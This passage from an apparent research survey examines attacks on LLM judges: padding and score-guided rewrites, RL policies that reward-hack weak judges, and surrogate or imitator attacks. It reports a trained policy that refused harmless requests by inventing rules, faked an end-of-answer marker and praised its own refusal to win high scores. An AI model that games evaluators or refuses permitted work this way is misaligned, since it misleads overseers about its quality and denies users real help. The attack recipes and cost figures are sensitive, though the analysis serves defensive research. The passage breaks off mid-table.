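Feedback matters more when known tricks fail against a judge. Li and colleagues tested two versions of PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud that returns scores on five criteria and an overall score. Five fixed attacks barely changed the scores of a flawed answer. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the answer repeatedly, guided by the returned scores, without correcting its errors. This alone produced no stable gain either. The scores swung widely only when they added irrelevant padding to the rewritten answer. The more expensive version gave overall scores from about 1 to about 8 out of 10, depending on the length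 of the padding. An adversary could submit several lengths and keep the one that scored highest. The researchers tested only one answer, so it is unclear how common this weakness is.

RobustJudge counts any net rise in score as a success, so its high success rates can reflect small gains. Across seven attacks on GPT-5, the average success rate was 82.8%, but the average net rise was equivalent to only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 92.1% and 2.6 points. Neither model's stronger reasoning gave it a clear advantage over older and smaller judges. For comparisons, the success rates include cases in which the judge would have chosen wrongly without any attack.

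Results also varied with the task. Averaged over three attacks and four small judges, attacks won 74% of comparisons between summaries of code, but only about 30% in mathematics, logic and factual recall, where the judge has firmer criteria. The prompt template also mattered. One attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with one template and 96.3% with another. An adversary who sees an attack fail on one judge therefore learns little about whether it would work on the same model with different instructions.

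### Selection, prompt revision and training compared

An adversary can use a score to select outputs, to revise the prompt that produces them, or to train the generator. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared these methods, allowing each the same number of outputs. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, removed the fixes, and had a 30-billion-parameter model propose plans that would score well under the old rules. Selecting the highest-scoring outputs (best-of-n) rediscovered 53.8% of the known loopholes, two methods of revising the prompt found 42.8% and 53.4%, and training found 61.3%.

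Putting the feedback in the prompt thus did no better than blind best-of-n sampling, but training on the feedback did better. The comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt and training methods had to avoid loopholes they had already used, while best-of-n did not. The score also came from a language model that simulated the regulations, so the study measures how well the methods find gaps in rules more than how well they win a judge's approval.

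Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that no method is always the most dangerous, using the example of a generator with only five possible outputs. If the judge overrates two rare and poor outputs, then as n grows, best-of-n first raises average true quality from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A limited shift in the generator's behaviour, which stands in for prompt revision, ends with a true quality of 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on such rare outputs. If the judge instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the same limited shift lowers true quality to 0.04, because a small change is enough when the generator already produces the flaw.

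These calculations use invented numbers, but Wahi also gives figures for a prompt revision in production that exploited the judge's preferred vocabulary, as the keyword-filled preamble described earlier did. The judge's pass rate for written rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. People can at least read a revised prompt and undo it, which is much harder with trained weights.

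### Training on the judge's scores

Training repeats the loop thousands of times and updates the policy with the results. Wang's study, the source of two cases in the opening section, tested 12 pairings of two policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges (0.6 to 8 billion). At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight grade-school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the answer but no reference solution, and the reward was a calibrated version of the judge's probability that the answer was correct. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem.

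Every few training steps, Wang tested the policy on 200 problems it had not trained on, with the policy choosing its most likely word at each point instead of sampling at random. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. Approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

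The next table covers the seven judges used to train the smaller policy. Discrimination is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing). The baseline for the last column is the starting accuracy of 33%.

| Judge | Discrimination before training | False approval rate before training | False approval rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
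|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The policies might have failed to improve because the training recipe was too weak to teach anything. The control run mentioned earlier, which rewarded true answers instead, tests this. On 500 problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), while the smaller one had no detectable gain (2.2 points, interval −1.5 to 5.9). The missing improvement can therefore be attributed to the judges only for the larger policy. The smaller policy's losses can still be attributed to the judge, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% in the control run but fell to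 2% under the worst judge.

A developer watching the training run could easily have missed the problem, because in 11 of the 12 combinations the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose for a while along with approval. In the four such cases that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy becoming less random, so it more often gave the answer that was already its most likely one. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled answers were 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

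The approved wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, as the faulty sum in the opening section did, so a filter for strange text would have caught almost none of them. In a sample of 220, the first error was most often a faulty plan for solving the problem (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28). Greater length doesn't explain the approvals either, since under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the wrong answers that won approval were shorter on average than those that did not.

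Judges that discriminated better held up better. Wang measured the damage as the share of the remaining room for error that training used up:

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f₀ is the false approval rate before training and f is the rate during it. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81. Over the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's discrimination and its value of h in steps 101 to 150 was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge also did better. Size was a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with h at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

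With the judges in the table, h reached 0.3 after an average of 13 to 49 steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 scored answers.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Wang's policies exploited errors they were already making constantly. Lyu and colleagues studied flaws that a policy rarely produces, using the 14 kinds of answer described earlier, which contain no mathematics. Their judges had the reference answers and returned only a verdict. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote 256 answers per step for 300 steps.

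Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. If the policy writes N answers per step, produces a flaw with probability p, and the judge accepts that flaw with probability f, the expected number of rewarded examples per step is

exposure = N × p × f

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the flaw with the highest exposure. To test this, they needed some flaws that the judge often accepted but the policy rarely produced, and others for which the reverse was true. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with answers that contained the 14 flaws. Answers with a given flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies so that every flaw appeared at every level.

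The judges' side of the product came from the audit of seven judges described earlier. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the newest of the seven, readily accepted only one flaw, a lone punctuation mark, which it marked correct on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers audited but did not train against, accepted no flaw on more than 1.5% of the problems.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to succeed was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest judge acceptance rate in six of those runs and the highest policy production rate in two. In five, it ranked highest on neither factor.

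Two smaller experiments show the arithmetic. Both used the same judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and added only two flaws to the training examples.

| Experiment | Flaw | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority that the answer is right | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Bare assertion that the answer is provable | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
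| B | Bare assertion that the answer is provable | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In experiment A, the claim of authority has an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33, and it succeeded first. The judge accepts the bare assertion more readily, but the policy produces it much less often. In experiment B, the bare assertion succeeded first. The policy produces the fake system message more often, but the judge usually rejects it. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and were right in both experiments and in the four others of this kind.

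Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, the number of steps before it began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, which suggests that exploitation begins after a fairly constant number of rewards. For experiment A, the fitted formula gave step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and exploitation actually began at step 60.

The judge's acceptance rate matters more once one flaw has spread to most of the policy's answers. A second flaw can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first and the policy still produces it. In six runs a second flaw did spread later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first.

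This makes it hard to fix a judge one flaw at a time. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one flaw, as a developer might after discovering it. In two runs, they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different flaw and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited, and it found a replacement with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted the outcome in three of the four runs, and the acceptance rate alone predicted it in none.

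### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on two sets of problems. Before training, the policy solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones. Exploitation occurred only on the hard set. It appeared in seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set they used.

The explanation lies in how GRPO turns verdicts into changes in the policy. For each group of eight answers to a problem, it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge approves a share q of the group, and each approval is worth 1, an approved answer is 1 − q above the average. The standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the approved answer receives an advantage of

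√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. An approved answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge approves, but only 0.54 if the judge approves six. A false approval has a larger effect on a hard problem, where it is often the only reward in its group, than on an easy one, where several correct answers are also rewarded. At the start of the actual runs, the average advantage of an approved answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

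To spread, a flaw also has to win approval more often than the policy's ordinary answers. In the masked run that exposure failed to predict, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the flaw that was expected to win, but it also accepted 26% of all the policy's answers. Producing the flaw therefore brought almost no benefit, and it never spread. On easy problems, where the judges approved more than 60% of answers, many flaws would have lowered the policy's reward. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

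### Flaws that a policy never samples

Three control runs without the deliberate seeding used the hard problems and the judge that was most vulnerable in the audit, and they produced no exploitation in 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted all 14 flaws every time, the unmodified policy would have received fewer than 0.03 false approvals per step, about 70 times below the lowest exposure at which exploitation began in the main runs. This is good evidence that a published loophole in a judge does not necessarily endanger a particular training run.

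It is weaker evidence about longer runs. Extending the timing formula to an exposure of 0.03 puts the start of exploitation at around 10,000 steps. Nobody has tested the formula near that range, and the policy might stop producing the flaw long before then, but 300 steps were too few to show the effect. A flaw that a policy samples once in ten thousand answers may just take longer to appear.

Wang's policies needed no seeding, apparently because the judge approved many of their wrong answers from the start. About three quarters of the smaller policy's early training answers were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge approved about 27% of wrong answers. With 64 answers per step, the exposure formula gives roughly 13 false approvals per step. These answers contained many different mistakes, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the exposure of a single flaw, but it is much larger.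 Giving the judge reference answers prevents most of these false approvals, and those that remain are mainly for strange answers that policies seldom write.

### The judge's accuracy or the gap in capability

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast exploitation develops. Some think it depends on the gap in capability between the policy and the judge. Wang attributes this view to Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and to a model of oversight by Engels and colleagues (2025). Others think it depends mostly on how well the judge can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of the policy.

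To separate the two accounts, Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's discrimination minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, then compared combinations for which the accounts' predictions differ. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40 over the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter one had a gap of 1.49 over the larger policy. If the gap determined how quickly a judge failed, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, h reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the first judge. The 0.5 threshold makes the second judge look better, because h barely reached it in some of that judge's runs, but at a threshold of 0.3 the first judge still failed 2.6 times sooner. A second pair of combinations gave a result in the same direction.

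These comparisons count against the gap account, but the 12 combinations together do not settle the question. The time until h reached 0.3 had a correlation of 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with the judge's discrimination. Both intervals include zero, and the interval for the difference between the correlations runs from 0.00 to 0.91. Wang acknowledges that these intervals are too narrow, because they treat combinations that share a judge or a policy as independent. More runs of the same kind would help only a little, and separating the explanations would take many more policies. The study has just two, so the policy's term in the gap takes only two values, and for either policy the gap is the judge's discrimination on another scale.

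Results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that more accurate judges are not necessarily safer. The fine-tuned verifier from the opening section, which had an accuracy of 0.979, was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from was exploited in one. Across their main set of judges, ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance.

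The two studies are compatible because they measured different errors. Wang measured discrimination on the policy's own wrong answers, the kind it later learned to exploit during training. Lyu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary answers, while the exploitation came from degenerate ones.

Neither study settles what happens when a policy is much more capable than its judge. Wang's judge was smaller than the policy in only one combination, and there the judge solved 58.5% of the test problems and the policy solved 61%, so their abilities were nearly equal. Lyu and colleagues' smallest verifier had a third of the policy's parameters and was never exploited, but it had the reference answers and did not need to solve the problems itself. The gap account is mainly about weaker judges assessing a strong policy's work without a reference, and none of these experiments tested that case.

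## Attacking a surrogate instead of the judge

The searches and training runs in the last section needed feedback from the judge under attack, often thousands of verdicts. An adversary who can submit only a few outputs to that judge can instead optimize an output against a surrogate they control, using as many trials as their resources allow, and submit only the final version to the target judge.

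### Three kinds of surrogate

Surrogates differ in how much they take from the target judge:

- **An existing model, used as it is.** The adversary downloads an open model, gives it a judging prompt and attacks it. This takes no queries to the target.
- **A model trained on similar data.** The adversary trains its own judge on labelled examples of the same task, such as a public collection of human preferences. This also takes no queries, but the adversary has to find or make the labels.
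- **An imitator.** The adversary sends texts to the target, records the verdicts, and trains a model to reproduce them. If the target also shows its written reasoning, the imitator can learn to reproduce that too, which researchers call distillation.

An imitator does need queries, but it needs them before the attack begins, and the texts can be entirely ordinary.

An attack that works on a surrogate trained to imitate a judge may not work on the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models to imitate a ground-truth model. Strongly selecting for outputs that the small models scored highly lowered the ground-truth model's scores, so the experiment failed as an attack on that model.

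### Origins in image recognition

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that they could reach only over the internet. The company MetaMind had trained it automatically on data the researchers uploaded. The classifier returned only a label for each image.

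The researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and had the target label them. They trained a small network on those labels, made a new image from each existing one by shifting it in the direction that most changed the network's output, and had the target label the new images. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds brought it to 6,400 labelled images. The new images lay where the network's answers were changing, where the target's labels were most useful for learning its boundaries.

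The researchers used the finished imitator to calculate how each pixel affected its error, then made every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increased that error. The target misread 78.72% of the altered digits, although people could still recognize them. When the imitator started from 150 standard test images instead of the hand-drawn ones, the target misread 84.24%. The same approach fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to other types of classifier.

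The imitators were poor classifiers. The one built from hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of standard test digits correctly, while the target's accuracy was about 95%. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks from an imitator with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two imitators with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that there was "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability".

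Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. They also compared nine network designs for the digit imitator. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83%, and transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%. The correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88, or about 0.81 without the design that copied the target's own. An imitator can therefore be much less accurate than the target and still be useful, but in this experiment the more accurate imitators usually produced attacks that transferred more often.

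### Attacking several surrogates at once

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used existing models as surrogates and made no queries to build them. They took five networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and altered 100 photographs that all five had classified correctly.

Between 61% and 95% of the images altered to make one network give any wrong label also misled another. When the researchers instead chose the wrong label in advance, the attack always worked on the surrogate, but at most 4% of the images received that label from another network.

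They then attacked four networks together and tested the result on the fifth. If J₁(x) is the probability that the first network gives image x the chosen label, and so on for the others, the attack looks for a small alteration that maximizes

(J₁(x) + J₂(x) + J₃(x) + J₄(x)) / 4

The reasoning was that an alteration that works on several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. The fifth network now gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images. The rate was highest (38% to 46%) for the three ResNet networks, each of which had two relatives among its four surrogates. It was 24% and 11% for the two networks without relatives. On Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data the researchers did not know, attacking four networks raised the success rate from 2% to 18%. The researchers had to judge by eye whether Clarifai's labels were close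 to the chosen one.

Winning a judge's approval is probably more like causing a particular mistake than causing any mistake at all, since damaging a bad essay seldom makes a judge approve it, while damaging a photograph can easily make a classifier wrong. If so, the 4% figure is the better guide to what an adversary should expect from a single unrelated surrogate, and it would be better to optimize the average score of several surrogate judges. The comparison is loose, though, because an image attack can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount and a text attack has to change whole words.

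### Universal phrases found on a small judge

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, applied surrogate attacks to language-model judges. Their surrogate was an unmodified FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They looked for a universal phrase, one that raises the score of any text it follows. They tried each word in an English word list at the end of 40 summaries of news articles, kept the word that raised the average score most, and repeated this until the phrase had four words.

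The phrase raised the surrogate's average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. Among the 16 summaries of each article, the one with the phrase almost always ranked first. The same phrase had mixed effects on three other judges. It raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral 7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. A phrase aimed at factual consistency changed Llama 2's average by only 0.01. According to the paper's abstract, transferred phrases lead judges to give maximum scores regardless of the text, but the highest average from these three judges for summaries was 4.44.

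The attack transferred better on a second task, scoring replies in a conversation. The table gives the average score for overall quality as the phrase gets longer.

| Words in the phrase | FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.93 | 2.32 | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 2.62 | 3.14 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 3.37 | 3.13 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 3.40 | 3.61 | 1.60 |
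| 4 | 4.63 | 3.09 | 2.36 | 1.61 |

The surrogate's score rises with every added word, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both give their highest scores at three words. With the fourth word, GPT-3.5 scores the replies lower than it did with no phrase. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases overfit the surrogate. The target judges' scores fall much as true quality does under best-of-n selection. An adversary who saw only the surrogate's scores would have submitted the four-word phrase. A handful of queries to GPT-3.5 would have shown that three words worked better, so even a few queries to the target judge can make a surrogate attack more effective.

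A modest rise in score can be enough to win a ranking. Llama 2 scored the six systems' unaltered replies almost equally, with averages between 2.27 and 2.46. Adding the three-word phrase raised the average only to 3.40, but nearly every reply with the phrase then ranked first.

Mistral may have appeared resistant because it barely responded to quality, rather than because it was robust. Its scores for summaries had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5. It was also easy to manipulate on the narrower question of whether a reply continued the conversation well, where a single word raised its average score from 2.01 to 3.30.

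All four models are obsolete. The attack is obsolete too, because a string of odd superlatives is easy to spot. Attacks produced with surrogates in more recent work were harder for a judge to recognize.

### Training a policy on an imitator

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an effective surrogate attack while studying which judges are good for training other models. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard that all the other judges should match, which makes it the target in the terms used here.

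The experiment had three stages:

1. The target scored a large collection of answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 usable examples. The answers came from a variety of models and covered a wide range of ordinary requests.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores. Some imitators gave a score immediately. Others first wrote out their reasoning, having learned to do so from the target's own reasoning, and then had a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the target's.
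3. They trained policies on the imitators' scores for up to 1,200 steps. There were three starting policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The target took no part in this training, but it scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests at intervals.

Policies trained on the imitators that gave scores immediately were soon getting nearly the maximum score from them. The target's scores for the same policies rose at first, then collapsed. Larger imitators delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters.

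Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter imitators that had learned the target's reasoning also earned nearly the maximum score from those imitators, but this time the target's scores rose too. The target's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Someone who saw only the scores would think the training method was a great success.

The answers were in fact useless. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the policy that started as Llama 3.1 8B and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused a harmless request, such as one for a short essay, by citing a rule it had invented to fit the request. It then added a false marker for the end of its answer, followed by an assessment praising the refusal. The target treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a high score.

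The attack fooled the target judge despite defenses that should have made this hard. The judge's prompt marked where the answer began and ended, and included an instruction to give a very low score to anything written to manipulate the judge. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist instructions hidden in other text. The judge still failed to detect the strategy after the researchers rewrote the prompt several times to describe it.

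### Success on a different judge

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the imitator or the policy. The benchmark also uses different requests, and compares answers instead of scoring each one separately.

In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions, it scored only 39.1%. A second policy, trained on an imitator that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. These scores are adjusted for style; without the adjustment, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%. Nemotron 70B, a much larger model built on Llama 3.1, scored 36.4% and 8.2% with the adjustment,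 so an 8-billion-parameter model could not have achieved such results without exploiting the judge.

The second policy used a strategy suited to comparisons between answers. It restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met and that the rival answer could not have been written to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as part of the user's request and marked the rival answer down.

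This result may not generalize to other models. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B did not match the Llama policy's performance, and Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. As in the exposure experiments, one starting model may happen to produce a widely effective strategy that another never does. The models on both sides of the benchmark are also from 2025 or earlier.

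### Agreement does not predict transfer

An adversary without access to the target has to choose a surrogate somehow, and the obvious way is to choose the one that agrees with the target most. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 ordinary answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

They multiplied it by 100, so 100 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column of the table shows how the target scored the policies at the end of training.

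| Imitator | What it learned from the target | Agreement | Target's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, writes reasoning | Scores and full reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| 4B, writes reasoning | Scores and full reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, writes reasoning | Scores and shorter reasoning | 85.99 | Mixed |
| 8B, writes reasoning | Scores only | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, writes reasoning | Scores only | 85.10 | Low |
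| 14B, scores immediately | Scores and grading criteria | 89.72 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately | Scores only | 87.82 | Low |

The 4B imitator that learned the target's reasoning and the 8B imitator that learned only from scores agree with the target almost equally well (85.94 and 85.99), but only attacks on the 4B imitator transferred.

The figure 85.99 appears in two rows, and one of them could be a copying error. The conclusion would still hold, because the two 4B imitators are less than a point apart in agreement with the target but had opposite results. The 14B imitator with grading criteria had the highest agreement in the table, and attacks on it failed.

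A simple calculation shows why agreement says so little about transfer. Suppose that the surrogate and the target each approve a share f of ordinary bad outputs, and that the target shares a fraction s of the surrogate's false approvals. They then agree on

1 − 2f(1 − s)

of the bad outputs. With f = 2%, two judges that never approve the same bad output still agree 96% of the time. If they share half their false approvals, they agree 98% of the time, and if they share all of them, 100%. The whole range from no transfer to complete transfer fits into four percentage points of agreement.

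Even a very precise measurement would cover the wrong outputs, because a trained policy ends up producing texts that are almost absent from ordinary data. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 resembled the eventual attack, a test on 738 answers would have a 93% chance of including none. The imitator's verdict on such a text depends on how it generalizes from its examples, and two models that fit the same examples can still judge unfamiliar text very differently.

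An adversary therefore can't pick a good surrogate from agreement figures, and low agreement with public models doesn't prove that a judge is safe. The direct test is to attack each candidate surrogate and submit a few of the results to the target judge. This takes some queries, but far fewer than a full search.

### What else could explain the transfer

Written reasoning does not by itself explain why these attacks transferred. The 4B and 8B imitators that learned only from scores also reasoned before scoring, and attacks on them failed. Attacks on an unmodified Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on also failed. It soon gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, but the target's scores for them improved only modestly.

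The failed imitators may also have lacked information about the target's standards, so the researchers had the target write specific grading criteria for each request and gave them to the 14B imitator, both while it learned and while it scored the policies. Agreement rose from 87.82 to 89.72, but the target still gave the final policies low scores. Knowing what the target is supposed to look for seems less useful to an attacker than knowing how it reaches its verdicts.

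The policies trained on weaker imitators might also have drifted too far from normal writing. The researchers tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14B imitator, and the target's scores collapsed with all of them.

Imitators did better when they learned from longer reasoning by the target. Training on its briefest reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to severe collapse, while about 200 tokens worked better and about 980 worked best. Agreement also rose with length, from 79.88 to 89.34, so this comparison can't show which of the two made the difference. The imitator's size matters too, since a 1.7B imitator trained on the full reasoning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In these experiments, learning the target's reasoning therefore seems necessary for transfer, but it is not sufficient.

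Two explanations remain, and the experiments can't distinguish between them. One is that the imitator learns the target's flaws. The target's written reasoning shows that it checks whether a rule allows the request, but accepts the answer's description of the rule. A model trained on thousands of pages of such reasoning could easily learn to do the same, and a policy trained against that model would learn to exploit this flaw.

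The other explanation is that learning to reason carefully removes the imitator's easily exploited flaws. A policy trained against a weak imitator settles on a flaw that only that imitator has, while one trained against a stronger imitator has to keep searching until it finds something that fools good judges in general. The long delay before the target's scores rose sharply and the success against GPT-4.1, whose reasoning no imitator had been trained to copy, both fit this explanation. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share some tendencies.

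One could separate these two explanations by training an imitator on another strong judge's reasoning and then testing the attack on gpt-oss-120b. If the attack still transferred, the target's own reasoning would not be essential. Liu, Yu and colleagues used only gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so the question is open. The answer matters for defence because hiding a judge's reasoning would help under the first explanation but do little under the second.

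### What the attacker pays

Using an existing model as the surrogate takes the fewest resources. Raina and colleagues needed one small model, 40 summaries and no queries to the target judge, but their attack transferred unreliably.

An imitator needs labels to train on, and the 164,000 examples that gpt-oss-120b labelled are too many to count as the "few or no queries" required by the third of the four claims in the opening section. But a direct attack would have needed more. A policy that trains for 1,200 steps at a batch size of 1,024 uses at least 1.2 million scores, over seven times as many. The same imitator can also be used for any number of attacks without new labels.

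Attackers can reduce the number of labels they need. Papernot and colleagues' collection of images doubled with every round, so they proposed letting it double only for the first few rounds and then adding a fixed number of images each time. Starting with 100 images, three rounds of doubling and three rounds of adding 200 images require 1,400 labels in total, compared with 6,400 for six rounds of doubling. The task here was recognizing handwritten digits, which is far simpler than judging open-ended writing, so imitating a judge of such writing may take many more labels.

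Computing time was the larger expense in the 2026 experiment. The figures below are calculated from the hardware and running times that Liu, Yu and colleagues report for a pointwise imitator that writes out its reasoning.

| Stage | Nvidia A100 processors | Hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the target's scores and reasoning | 8 | 20–30 | 160–240 |
| Reinforcement learning for the imitator | 32 | 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
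| Training the policy, including running the imitator | 64 | 120 | 7,680 |

The total is roughly 8,500 to 9,200 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $17,000 to $18,000, plus the cost of the labels. The second stage mainly taught the imitator to format its verdicts properly, so an attacker might be able to skip most of it. Training on comparisons took about six times as long as training on scores on the same hardware, because the number of verdicts grows with the square of the number of answers in each group.

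A small company could afford these sums, which are much lower than experts once expected. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) said that only a handful of companies could build a substitute for GPT-3, and that an attack would be easy to trace back to them. That may have been true of copying everything such a model can do, but a surrogate only has to copy the judge's verdicts, and a model with 4 billion parameters was enough for that.

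The target's reasoning may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its reasoning is visible. Its weights are also public, so an attacker with enough hardware could train a policy directly against it, without a surrogate. A judge's owner can keep both the weights and the reasoning private and still return scores. In these experiments, attacks on imitators trained only on scores did not transfer. But another attack fooled GPT-4.1 without using any of its scores or reasoning, and OpenAI has never released that model's weights.

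## When separately trained judges share errors

The policy that learned to fool gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training. A second judge could catch most optimized outputs if this result is unusual, but would add little protection if it is typical. Finding out which is true first requires measuring how often two judges make the same mistake.

### Transfer as a conditional probability

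Take all the bad outputs that judge A approves. The transfer rate from A to B is the share of them that judge B approves too:

P(B approves | A approves and the output is bad)

Suppose each judge approves a share f = 5% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, B approves 5% of the outputs that fooled A, the same as for any other bad output. If their verdicts on bad outputs have a correlation of ρ (counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0), both judges approve a share f² + ρf(1 − f) of them. Dividing by f, the share that A approves, gives a transfer rate of

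f + ρ(1 − f)

If two judges each pass 5% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance that the second judge passes a bad output the first has passed is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 52.5%. A defender who assumed independence would expect one bad output in 400 to pass both judges, but about one in 38 would.

When the judges have different false approval rates, transfer also depends on the direction. Suppose A approves 5% of bad outputs, and B approves those plus another 15%. Everything that fools A then fools B, but only a quarter of what fools B fools A. The correlation is 0.46 in both directions, so an attacker can't use it to work out which judge would make the better surrogate. A transfer rate from A to B also means little without B's ordinary false approval rate. A rate of 60% is unremarkable if B approves 60% of all bad outputs.

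### Ordinary and optimized outputs

Nearly all published error correlations were measured on ordinary outputs, and optimizing the outputs can change those correlations completely. Suppose a tenth of bad outputs look convincing, and two judges, A and B, each independently approve half of the convincing ones and none of the rest. The table shows what happens if an adversary makes all its outputs convincing, or gives them a quirk that only A rewards.

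| Bad outputs | A approves | B approves | Transfer from A to B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
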